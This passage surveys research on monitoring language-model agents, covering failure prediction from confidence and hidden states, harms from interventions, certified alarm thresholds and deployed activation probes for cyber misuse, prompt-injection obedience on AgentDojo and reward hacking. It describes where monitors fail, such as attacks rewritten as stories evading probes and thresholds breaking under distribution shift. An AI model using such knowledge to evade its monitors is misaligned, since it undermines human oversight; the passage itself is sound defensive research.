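The output of large models can also give little warning of failure. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on research questions that required web searches. At each step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. At the end of the run, this number separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all scored 0.60 or less, and at 90% of the run they were all still below 0.70. Combining the measures did not help.

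These AUROCs pool different questions, so the early signals could not even identify the hard questions well. A monitor also can't know what share of a run is complete while the agent is working. In a different test, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that measuring a monitor after 25% of a run instead of after a fixed number of rounds raised its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63, because where the 25% mark falls depends on the run's final length. A monitor in real use might therefore do slightly worse than the halfway figures suggest.

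Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its confidence of 65% to 70% was in this search, which it later dropped. It then searched for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and found the right person only after combining the clues. This example comes from the BrowseComp benchmark, where 87% of runs contained a switch.

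The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. That fits the explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. Li and colleagues did not examine hidden states, but if agents often change direction, a hidden state from an early round may also reflect a plan that has no bearing on the final answer.

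### Representational commitment

Another approach compares the hidden states of several runs of the same task, to see whether the agent has settled on a course of action. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each, using search tools. They took the hidden state at the last token of a given step $s$ in each of the $n$ runs and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

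$$\text{similarity}_s = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

They call high similarity *representational commitment*. They measured how stable the agent's behaviour was by dividing the standard deviation of its runs' step counts by the mean. By this measure, an agent is stable if its runs take 12 and 13 steps, but not if they take 5 and 25.

When runs on the same question had more similar hidden states at step 4, the agent's behaviour varied less (correlation −0.35). The relation also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and Phi-3-14B (−0.36). But a simple comparison of the text that the agents had retrieved predicted variability better (−0.63), and the link with hidden states disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for that text. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and go on to behave similarly. On hard questions, hidden-state similarity was unrelated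 to variability even without that control (−0.02).

Consistent behaviour did not indicate a correct answer. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that Llama usually answered correctly and 0.93 for those where it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Probes trained to predict whether a single run was correct had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. Llama got 64 questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten, which left few questions with both right and wrong runs to compare.

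Mehta and Datta suggest using the measure to decide where to collect more samples or evidence. With three partial runs per question, a monitor predicted whether behaviour would be stable with an average AUROC of 0.81. This figure probably comes from an easier version of the test that left out the middle 60% of questions. The same series reaches 0.97 with ten runs, which matches the score reported for that version. The monitor also triples the computation needed for the early steps.

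They then tried to make the agent settle by telling it at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Variability was 28% lower than when they added neutral text of the same length. It was also 15% lower than in the unmodified agent, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction and 92% without it.

### Steering by the shape of the path

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, used the token trajectory to decide when an agent should think harder. They kept one hidden state per turn, $h_t$, taken at the end of the latest input before the agent acts. Their first measure, temporal curvature, is the cosine between successive movements:

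$$\kappa_t = \frac{(h_t - h_{t-1}) \cdot (h_{t-1} - h_{t-2})}{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert \, \lVert h_{t-1} - h_{t-2} \rVert}$$

Curvature is what Mir called acceleration, but measured between turns instead of layers. A path that moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and then partly back to (1, 1) has a curvature of −0.71. The other measure, variance slope, shows whether the hidden states spread out or move closer together as turns accumulate.

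Liang and colleagues examined Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, coding and the customer-service dialogues of τ-Bench. In failed runs, the hidden states reversed direction slightly more, with an average curvature 0.03 to 0.15 lower than in successful runs, and spread out less. The comparisons mix different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain these results.

The steering test used the two Qwen models on τ-Bench's retail and airline dialogues. These models can write out a long chain of reasoning before acting, or act immediately. All the triggered policies made the model reason in the first two turns, when curvature is not yet defined, and after that only when a measure crossed a threshold. The table shows averages over the two models and two domains.

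| When the model reasons | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Always | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| When variance slope is high | 38.1% | 94,800 |
| When curvature is low | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| When a trained classifier predicts failure | 39.7% | 96,400 |

Liang and colleagues report an increase from 24.1% to 39.6%. The higher figure matches the average of the better of the two geometric triggers in each of the four settings, and the curvature threshold also differed between settings. More than two-thirds of the gain comes from reasoning in the first two turns, which uses no hidden-state signal. The geometric triggers add at most 4.7 points.

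Even those points may not come from detecting failure. The variance trigger turns reasoning on when the slope is high, but successful runs had higher slopes than failed ones in all six comparisons. The trigger was therefore more likely to fire on runs that resembled successful ones, yet it still beat the fixed policies on average. Some extra reasoning in later turns may help regardless of what triggers it. Qwen3-14B solved 39.3% of the retail tasks when it reasoned before every lookup, almost the same as the 39.7% it solved when curvature triggered the reasoning. The experiments lack a control policy that reasons equally often but at random turns.

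### Harm from interventions

Acting on accurate predictions of failure can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a critic that predicts from the text of a run whether it will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with no intervention, with undoing and with warnings.

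| Agent | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 / 54.7 / 49.7 | 18.9 / 12.2 / 10.0 | 5.8 / 6.9 / 7.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 / 68.7 / 66.7 | 34.4 / 27.8 / 31.1 | 14.7 / 15.0 / 13.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 / 38.5 / 36.7 | 46.7 / 16.7 / 14.4 | 16.1 / 15.8 / 16.5 |

Intervention lowered success in every case on HotpotQA and GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 to 32 points. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with warnings based on the critic's unadjusted scores.

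Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. Then

$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Intervention therefore helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89%, and intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or 82%, and the predicted gain is about 4.5 points. For MiniMax-M2.1, the rate of ruined successes was 7.3 times the rate of rescued failures, so intervention would help only if the agent failed at least 88% of its tasks, and it failed only 36% on HotpotQA.

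Better prediction would not have solved the problem. For Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, success was 51% when the critic chose when to intervene and 49% when the same number of interventions were made at random. With perfect foresight, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added 4 to 8 points across the three agents. Almost all the harm in this test came from interruptions in the first two steps, which is also when alarms save the most tokens. The agent often already had the right answer by then and abandoned it after the interruption.

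Much of the critic's AUROC may come from differences in difficulty between tasks, since it is computed on pooled steps from runs of only 21 test tasks. Vasudev and colleagues do not report a within-task AUROC.

By the same formula, a system that aborts runs without retrying them has an $r$ of zero, so it can only lower the success rate. At its 90% target, the abort cascade loses about a tenth of the agent's successes to save tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the saved tokens could be used for.

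Waiting until a run has finished avoids the damage that interrupting it can do. With a perfect judge, choosing the better of two complete runs would have added 7 to 11 points on HotpotQA. In Li and colleagues' experiments, restarting an agent when its final confidence was low also worked better than interrupting it midway. But both methods require every run to finish, so they lose the compute savings that make early detection attractive.

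## Turning a score into an alarm

A monitor that stops an agent or calls in a reviewer needs a threshold, which the operator has to set before seeing the runs it will apply to. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a useful threshold exists. Suppose a monitor scores 100 healthy runs and 10 failing ones. Eight healthy runs get the highest scores, the ten failures come next, and the other 92 healthy runs come last. Each failure outranks 92 of the 100 healthy runs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But if the operator can accept false alarms on only 5% of healthy runs, the threshold has to lie among the top eight scores, and the monitor misses all ten failures.

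Two monitors with similar AUROCs can also catch different shares of failures at the same false-alarm limit. *CURA* tests a monitor that uses an agent's logs and screenshots instead of its hidden states. The monitor's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for a count of the tokens in each run, a difference that could be due to chance. When both were allowed at most 20% false alarms, *CURA*'s monitor caught 56% of failures during the run and the token count caught 38%. At a limit of 5%, they caught about the same share, 24% and 27%.

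### False alarms over a whole run

As in the abort cascade, every extra check gives a healthy run another chance to set off a false alarm. If each of $n$ checks has a false positive rate of $p$ and the checks are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Checks per run, each with a 5% rate | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

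To keep the rate for a ten-check run at 5%, each check could have a rate of only about 0.5%.

Real checks are not independent, because the hidden states in one round depend on mostly the same text as those in the round before. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence the false alarm rate for a whole run can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$. For ten checks at 5%, the rate is 5% if the same healthy runs set off every check and 50% if each check flags different runs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which a growing dataset with no real effect was tested 100 times at the 5% level. Because the tests shared data, the false positive rate was 37.6%, whereas 100 independent tests would have given 99.4%.

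The false-alarm rate per check therefore does not determine the rate per run, so an operator has to measure the rate per run directly. The operator can record the highest score each healthy run reaches at any check and set the threshold on those maxima, which already reflect how the checks overlap. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) likewise counts a whole output as a false alarm if any step triggers one. Alternatively, the operator can use a sequential test, whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the monitor checks. *CURA* tried such a test with a 10% limit, which kept false alarms to 9.7% and gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures.

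The false positive rate should be measured over whatever unit a person reviews. If a system retries a task up to ten times, and a person opens the task whenever any attempt sets off the alarm, all the attempts at that task form one unit. A monitor with an acceptable false positive rate per attempt could still send most healthy tasks to review.

### Certifying a threshold from healthy cases

If we choose the threshold so that five of 100 healthy cases exceed it, the false positive rate on new cases may still be higher than 5%, because another 100 cases would have given a different threshold. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), thresholds chosen this way kept the true rate below the target only about half the time.

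A stricter method chooses a threshold that gives, say, 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. In its simplest form, the operator takes the highest score among $m$ healthy cases as the threshold, and the alarm goes off only above it. Let $t$ be the score that exactly 5% of all healthy cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below $t$, which happens only if all $m$ cases score below $t$. Each does so with probability 0.95, so for independent cases

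$$P(\text{threshold too low}) = 0.95^m$$

This must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} = 58.4$$

The operator therefore needs 59 independent healthy cases. The risk of setting the threshold too low is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the general formula: for a false positive rate of $\alpha$ and a risk of $\delta$, the operator needs at least $\log \delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ cases. At 95% confidence, a 10% false positive rate requires 29 cases, a 1% rate 299 and a 0.1% rate 2,995.

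More cases allow a less extreme threshold. With 100 healthy cases, one can score above a threshold certified for 5%, and four can score above a threshold certified for 10%. The abort cascade uses the same kind of calculation to bound how many successful runs survive. All of these calculations require independent cases, so 59 steps of one run, or 59 attempts at one task, do not count as 59 cases.

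A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer and colleagues compare the high-confidence guarantee with one that holds only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. If $k$ of $n$ healthy outputs set off the alarm, the average guarantee requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For a 5% rate, 19 healthy outputs without a false alarm are enough. But an operator has only one calibration set, and the threshold it produces may give a false-alarm rate above the target. In tests on mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, with a separate model scoring each step, both methods kept false alarms within their guarantees, and the average version caught more wrong solutions. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an average guarantee for a monitor that examines the text of agent runs. With a nominal 10% limit on false alarms, the monitor caught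 between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

### Missed failures and new settings

Certification uses only healthy cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch failures. A threshold above every possible score, for example, would never cause a false alarm or catch a failure. With a certified false-alarm limit of 10%, *CURA* flagged 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on media-player or document tasks, where failing runs tended to end quickly and without visible trouble.

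The guarantee also holds only while new healthy cases resemble the old ones. When a stronger model took over the planning in the same system, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. Monitors that use only text have this problem too. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-similarity guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models during calibration. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

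An alarm may need a new threshold when the failure rate changes, even if healthy cases keep the same scores. *HalluScan* (2026) chose thresholds that maximised F1 in one subject and applied them to others. Hallucination rates ranged from 93% on scientific questions to 2.5% on common-sense ones. Thresholds from subjects with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.06 on the common-sense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. Rathmayr and colleagues advise operators whose hallucination rate differs from RAGTruth's to set their own threshold for the observer probes.

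Updating the monitored model can make a probe outdated even if its users and tasks stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise inputs such as harmful requests and personal data, then changed the models but not the probes. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests, while LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. Across all the updates, the personal-data probes lost a median of 14 percentage points of recall at a 5% false positive rate. Mapping the updated model's activations back onto the original model's, which requires no new labels, fixed all 111 degraded probes that Duan tried to repair.

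### Four settings, tested as alarms

Gao tested whether activation monitors that rank cases well also work as alarms with certified thresholds. None of the four tasks involved hallucination:

- recognising requests where a lot is at stake
- predicting, before the answer begins, whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request
- predicting whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will obey an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool result, using the AgentDojo benchmark
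- predicting whether an agent working in a web-based customer database will fail its task, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B

Each task had a monitor based on visible information, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. Gao fixed thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, at 95% confidence, before applying them to the test cases. The last two columns give the share of positive cases caught and the false-alarm rate.

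| Task and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text | 0.940 | 37.8% / 0.3% | 66.6% / 5.0% |
| High stakes, probe | 0.945 | 50.0% / 1.0% | 64.6% / 2.0% |
| High stakes, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
| Refusal, text | 0.899 | 61.3% / 4.7% | 74.1% / 11.8% |
| Refusal, probe | 0.934 | 71.9% / 1.8% | 77.8% / 8.7% |
| Refusal, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
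| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% / 2.7% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, probe on last token | 0.803 | 5.3% / 0% | 52.6% / 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% / 0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, probe on average of tokens | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 10.5% / 0% |
| Web agent, probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Adding activations to the text monitor clearly improved detection on the first two tasks. At the 5% limit, detection rose by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% limit the gains were smaller, and the gain for high-stakes requests could have been zero. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the remaining 762 the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points.

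On AgentDojo, the monitor with the highest AUROC was the least useful alarm. It caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. Part of the reason may be that its AUROC of 0.922 measures how well it ranks single attempts, while each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The threshold therefore had to exceed the highest score in nearly every harmless case. The text monitor also did worse with more attempts per case. At the 5% limit, it caught 5 of 14 positive cases when each had one attempt, and 2 of 38 when each had ten.

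The other three AgentDojo monitors exceeded their 10% limit, with false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of the 75 cases that included a harmless attempt. The calibration data had supported a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9% for the last-token probe, but it raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.2%. The two sets used different user tasks, which apparently was enough to invalidate the threshold. An overall rate can also hide a concentration of false alarms in certain tasks. At the 5% limit, all of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

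The web-agent monitor had a false-alarm rate of zero only because it could not raise an alarm. The test data contained 2,237 checks, but the calibration data had only 23 independent healthy task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal probe specifically for false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

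### Three levels of claim

Gao separates three claims that people tend to confuse when a monitor has a high AUROC. The weakest, *representation accessibility*, is that the activations contain usable information about the outcome, which a probe shows by ranking new cases. *Restricted predictive value* means that the activations improve on a strong monitor limited to the information visible at the same moment. *Alarm-policy validity* requires a threshold, fixed in advance, that stays within its false-alarm limit on enough new cases and catches enough of the failures. The high-stakes and refusal monitors reached the second level, the AgentDojo and web-agent monitors reached only the first, and none reached the third.

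That verdict depends partly on the definition of "enough" as catching 80% of positive cases at both limits, which Gao describes as a project rule and not a universal standard. An operator satisfied with catching 64% of high-stakes requests with under 1% false alarms might accept the combined monitor.

The AgentDojo evidence is also limited. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases beforehand, but the test had only 38. Catching none of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The test covered one attack and one layer of a 7B model, and the high-stakes and refusal analyses reused benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had already seen. The study also did not measure the burden of reviews or wrongly blocked actions. It shows that good rankings did not establish these monitors as reliable alarms, but it does not show how often activation monitors fail in general.

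### What activations can add to the text

A model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information about the outcome that the input lacks. If $O$ is everything the model has processed, $A = f(O)$ its activations and $Y$ the outcome to predict, Gao writes this as

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $O$. An ideal reader with the same text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could work out the activations and apply any probe to them. The same limit applies inside the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains that later layers add no information about the input but can make that information easier to use. The argument requires the reader to have everything the model had, because activations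 can contain information missing from the reader's text if the reader lacks the system prompt or a tool result.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that computation can make new information usable to real readers, who have limited skill and computing power. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but someone who cannot factor it still learns something when told what they are. A language model's processing can similarly make information in a text easier to use. A probe can therefore beat a text classifier, or match it with fewer labelled examples or less computation, even with no information beyond what the text determines. How much the probe adds depends on the reader it is compared with.

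*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much hidden states add to a baseline that combines the text, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, hidden states alone detected invented ones with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.91, respectively. But the baseline already scored 0.989 and 0.971, and adding hidden states raised these figures by only 0.002 and 0.004. Multiple-choice questions showed larger gains of 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response rather than just the chosen option.

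Gao's results fit this pattern. The gain at the 5% limit was largest for high-stakes requests, where the text monitor used only simple word features. It was smaller for refusals and absent on AgentDojo, where the text monitors also used forecasts from a 14B language model. This evidence is only suggestive because the tasks differ in many other ways.

A more direct test uses the same model as the reader. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question. They tested Qwen3-14B and 32B and Gemma-4-12B and 31B. They trained one monitor on activations from the original exchange, and trained each of the others separately on activations from the same model processing an altered version.

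| What the model processed | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The original exchange | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| The same text, with an added system prompt | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| The same text, packed into a single message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87 to 0.91 |

The original activations always did best, but by at most 0.014 over the strongest alternative. An ideal reader could have closed that gap using either of the two versions that keep the original wording, since they contain all the original text. The information limit does not apply to a paraphrase, which loses the exact wording. The original activations often had a larger advantage on questions where paraphrasing changed how the model behaved. The same model can therefore recover most of what these monitors detect by reading the text a second time. The small remainder may matter most when behaviour depends on exact wording.

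The main practical advantage of activations is therefore still their low overhead. Gao found that recording one layer added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.07% for a batch of eight, not counting the probe. But a signal that takes little computation to obtain may be weak. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced their separate scoring model with Mistral-7B's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions detected at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about half.

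## Activation monitors in deployed systems

Several companies already run monitors on the internal states of deployed models, but few of these monitors look for wrong answers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a probe to screen traffic for misuse, such as requests for help with an attack, before a language model checks some of it. According to the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the Japanese company Rakuten uses a token-level detector to find personal data so that it does not pass the data on to outside providers.

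### Probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that check only the user's input. An attacker's question can look almost the same as a defender's, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. Each probe takes hidden states from one layer in the middle of the model, scores every token, and combines the scores into one number for the input.

Combining the token scores was the hard part because the training inputs were short, while Gemini accepts about a million tokens. For the long tests, Kramár and colleagues placed a request before, after or among whole code repositories. If the ten tokens of a harmful request score 6 each and 1,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.93, which does not trigger an alarm with a threshold of 0. The maximum is 6, which does trigger it, but so would a single stray token with a score of 6 in harmless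 code. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 6 for the harmful request and −0.3 for the stray token, so only the request triggers the alarm.

The probe they selected uses a weighted version of this window:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is a positive weight that the probe computes from the token's hidden state. The table compares this probe with other ways of combining scores and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the input. MultiMax adds the highest token scores from several learned scorers. The last column uses attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

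| Classifier | Harmless short inputs flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| Best ten-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
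| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

A probe that averaged over the whole input missed nearly every attack in a long text. Training the attention-weighted probe on long inputs also solved this problem, cutting its misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe needed only short training inputs, but it remained weak against rewritten attacks and missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash.

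At a false positive rate of 0.7%, a million harmless requests produce 7,000 alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore pair the probe with a language model, Flash. The probe clears inputs that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and Flash decides the cases in between. This cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. They report the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The thresholds are fixed because an attacker could exploit random routing by resubmitting a request until it got through.

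These results informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so the rates on live traffic may differ.

### A monitor with memory for long agent runs

The Gemini probe searches for the most suspicious short passage without using what came before it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that keeps a memory of the whole conversation. This probe, Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), monitors the company's model Beam-501B-A23B for harmful requests and harmful assistance while the model acts as an agent.

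ICP takes the hidden state at one layer, reduces its 5,120 numbers to 64, and updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token. The update rule belongs to a simple recurrent network called a minGRU:

$$m_t = (1 - g_t) \odot m_{t-1} + g_t \odot c_t$$

The gate $g_t$ and the new content $c_t$ both depend on the current token, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The memory keeps its old value where the gate is 0 and takes the new content where the gate is 1. A logistic regression on the memory gives the score. The probe has about 350,000 weights in all.

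For training, a language model divided 52,387 conversations into chunks of one request, action or explanation each, and labelled about a million chunks as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Alfano and colleagues then set thresholds so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations would trigger an alarm. The table gives results for chunks of new conversations. Partial AUROC covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

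| Monitor | Partial AUROC | Harmful chunks caught, 1% / 5% setting | Harmless chunks flagged, 1% / 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP (recurrent memory) | 0.884 | 65.0% / 93.1% | 1.6% / 10.8% |
| Attention over all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 57.3% / 95.5% | 1.2% / 16.0% |
| Current token only | 0.835 | 50.3% / 83.3% | 1.4% / 8.7% |
| Weighted average of earlier tokens | 0.786 | 43.4% / 88.4% | 1.7% / 16.7% |
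| Kimi K3, prompted with the text | 0.781 | 27.7% / 72.7% | 0.9% / 7.2% |

Memory helped the probe find the harmful part of a conversation, but token order seems to have mattered much less. The attention probe in the second row has a single layer and no signal for position, so its only information about order is whatever Beam's hidden states already contain. It still came within 0.013 of ICP. A direct test would shuffle the earlier hidden states and measure how much the recurrent probe's performance drops, but Alfano and colleagues did not run one. The weighted average did worse than no memory at all, perhaps because its weights cannot adjust to the current token.

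The benefit of memory also depends on the task and the amount of training data. ICP's partial AUROC for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm was 0.950, compared with 0.939 for the probe limited to the current token. When trained on only 10,000 labelled chunks, the two did about equally well at locating harm. A failure monitor trained on a few thousand labelled runs might therefore gain nothing from a recurrent memory.

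ICP's lead over Kimi K3 is smaller than it appears from the recall figures. At the 5% setting, ICP also flagged more harmless chunks, and for whole conversations it caught 94.1% of harmful cases while Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The same labelling process produced the test labels and ICP's training labels, which favours ICP over a language model that received only a prompt. On isolated requests from another benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than ICP at low false positive rates.

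The false-alarm rate varied widely with the kind of traffic. At the 5% setting, ICP flagged 0.6% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment data, and 19% of harmless conversations in a small set from the security company Gray Swan. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had carried out against Beam. ICP reduced the share that succeeded without an alarm from 8.3% to 0.6%. The attacker had received no feedback from ICP, so one that could adapt to the probe might do better.

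### What carries over from misuse to failure

A judge can usually identify misuse, such as a request for a working attack, by reading the conversation and a policy. Failure depends on facts that may not be in the conversation, such as whether a cited court case exists or whether the agent's code will pass its tests. A language model could label a million chunks for ICP by reading them, but labeling failures requires a correct answer, a test, a web search or the outcome of the run.

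Methods developed for monitoring long inputs still apply to detecting errors in long answers. Averaging across the text hides a false date in a 3,000-word answer just as it hides a harmful request in a code repository. But the probe designs that fixed this problem do not necessarily improve detection on short texts. When Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on TruthfulQA with Gemma-2-9B, the attention-based and automatically discovered designs scored between 0.91 and 0.95, and plain logistic regression scored 0.93.

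Taking the maximum score over a whole run is riskier for detecting failures than for detecting harmful inputs. One harmful request makes the whole input harmful, but an agent may make a mistake at step 5 and correct it at step 8. A maximum would keep the alarm on for the rest of the run, so a score that can fall again is better here.

Labels that mark where a problem occurs also help monitors locate it. Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent probe with either one label per chunk or one label per conversation. In the first of three matched comparisons, partial AUROC for locating harmful assistance was 0.863 with chunk labels and 0.614 with conversation labels. Conversation labels did slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, 0.958 against 0.947. An operator who wants to know which step went wrong therefore needs step labels, while outcome labels may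 be enough to choose which finished runs to review.

Training data should also include real conversations. When Alfano and colleagues trained ICP only on synthetic conversations, its partial AUROC on deployment and vendor conversations was 0.698. When they trained it on a mixture of about the same size that included real conversations, it was 0.836. Training only on synthetic failures, such as answers with a deliberately altered number, probably has the same weakness.

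A cascade is harder to build for failures than for attacks. A second language model can detect an attack from the text, but it will pass a false answer if it makes the same factual error as the first. The second stage of a hallucination monitor therefore needs a source of evidence, such as a search engine. However, a failure monitor usually has no adversary who rewrites inputs to evade it, although training the model against the monitor's score can create similar pressure.

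Some newer monitors fall between the two categories. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, is a failure of the model, not the user. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own agents for misaligned and unauthorised behaviour, with activation probes as its lowest layer. Both concern misconduct, which may leave a different internal signal from an unintentional error, such as a wrong date.

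### Invented names and facts in long answers

The probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* is the closest thing to a practical hallucination monitor. It scores each token as the model writes, to detect entities (names, dates, places, citations and similar details) that are false or that the labeller could not confirm. Scoring tokens removes the need to wait for a complete sentence and extract its claims.

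The models wrote long answers to factual questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each entity in them. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

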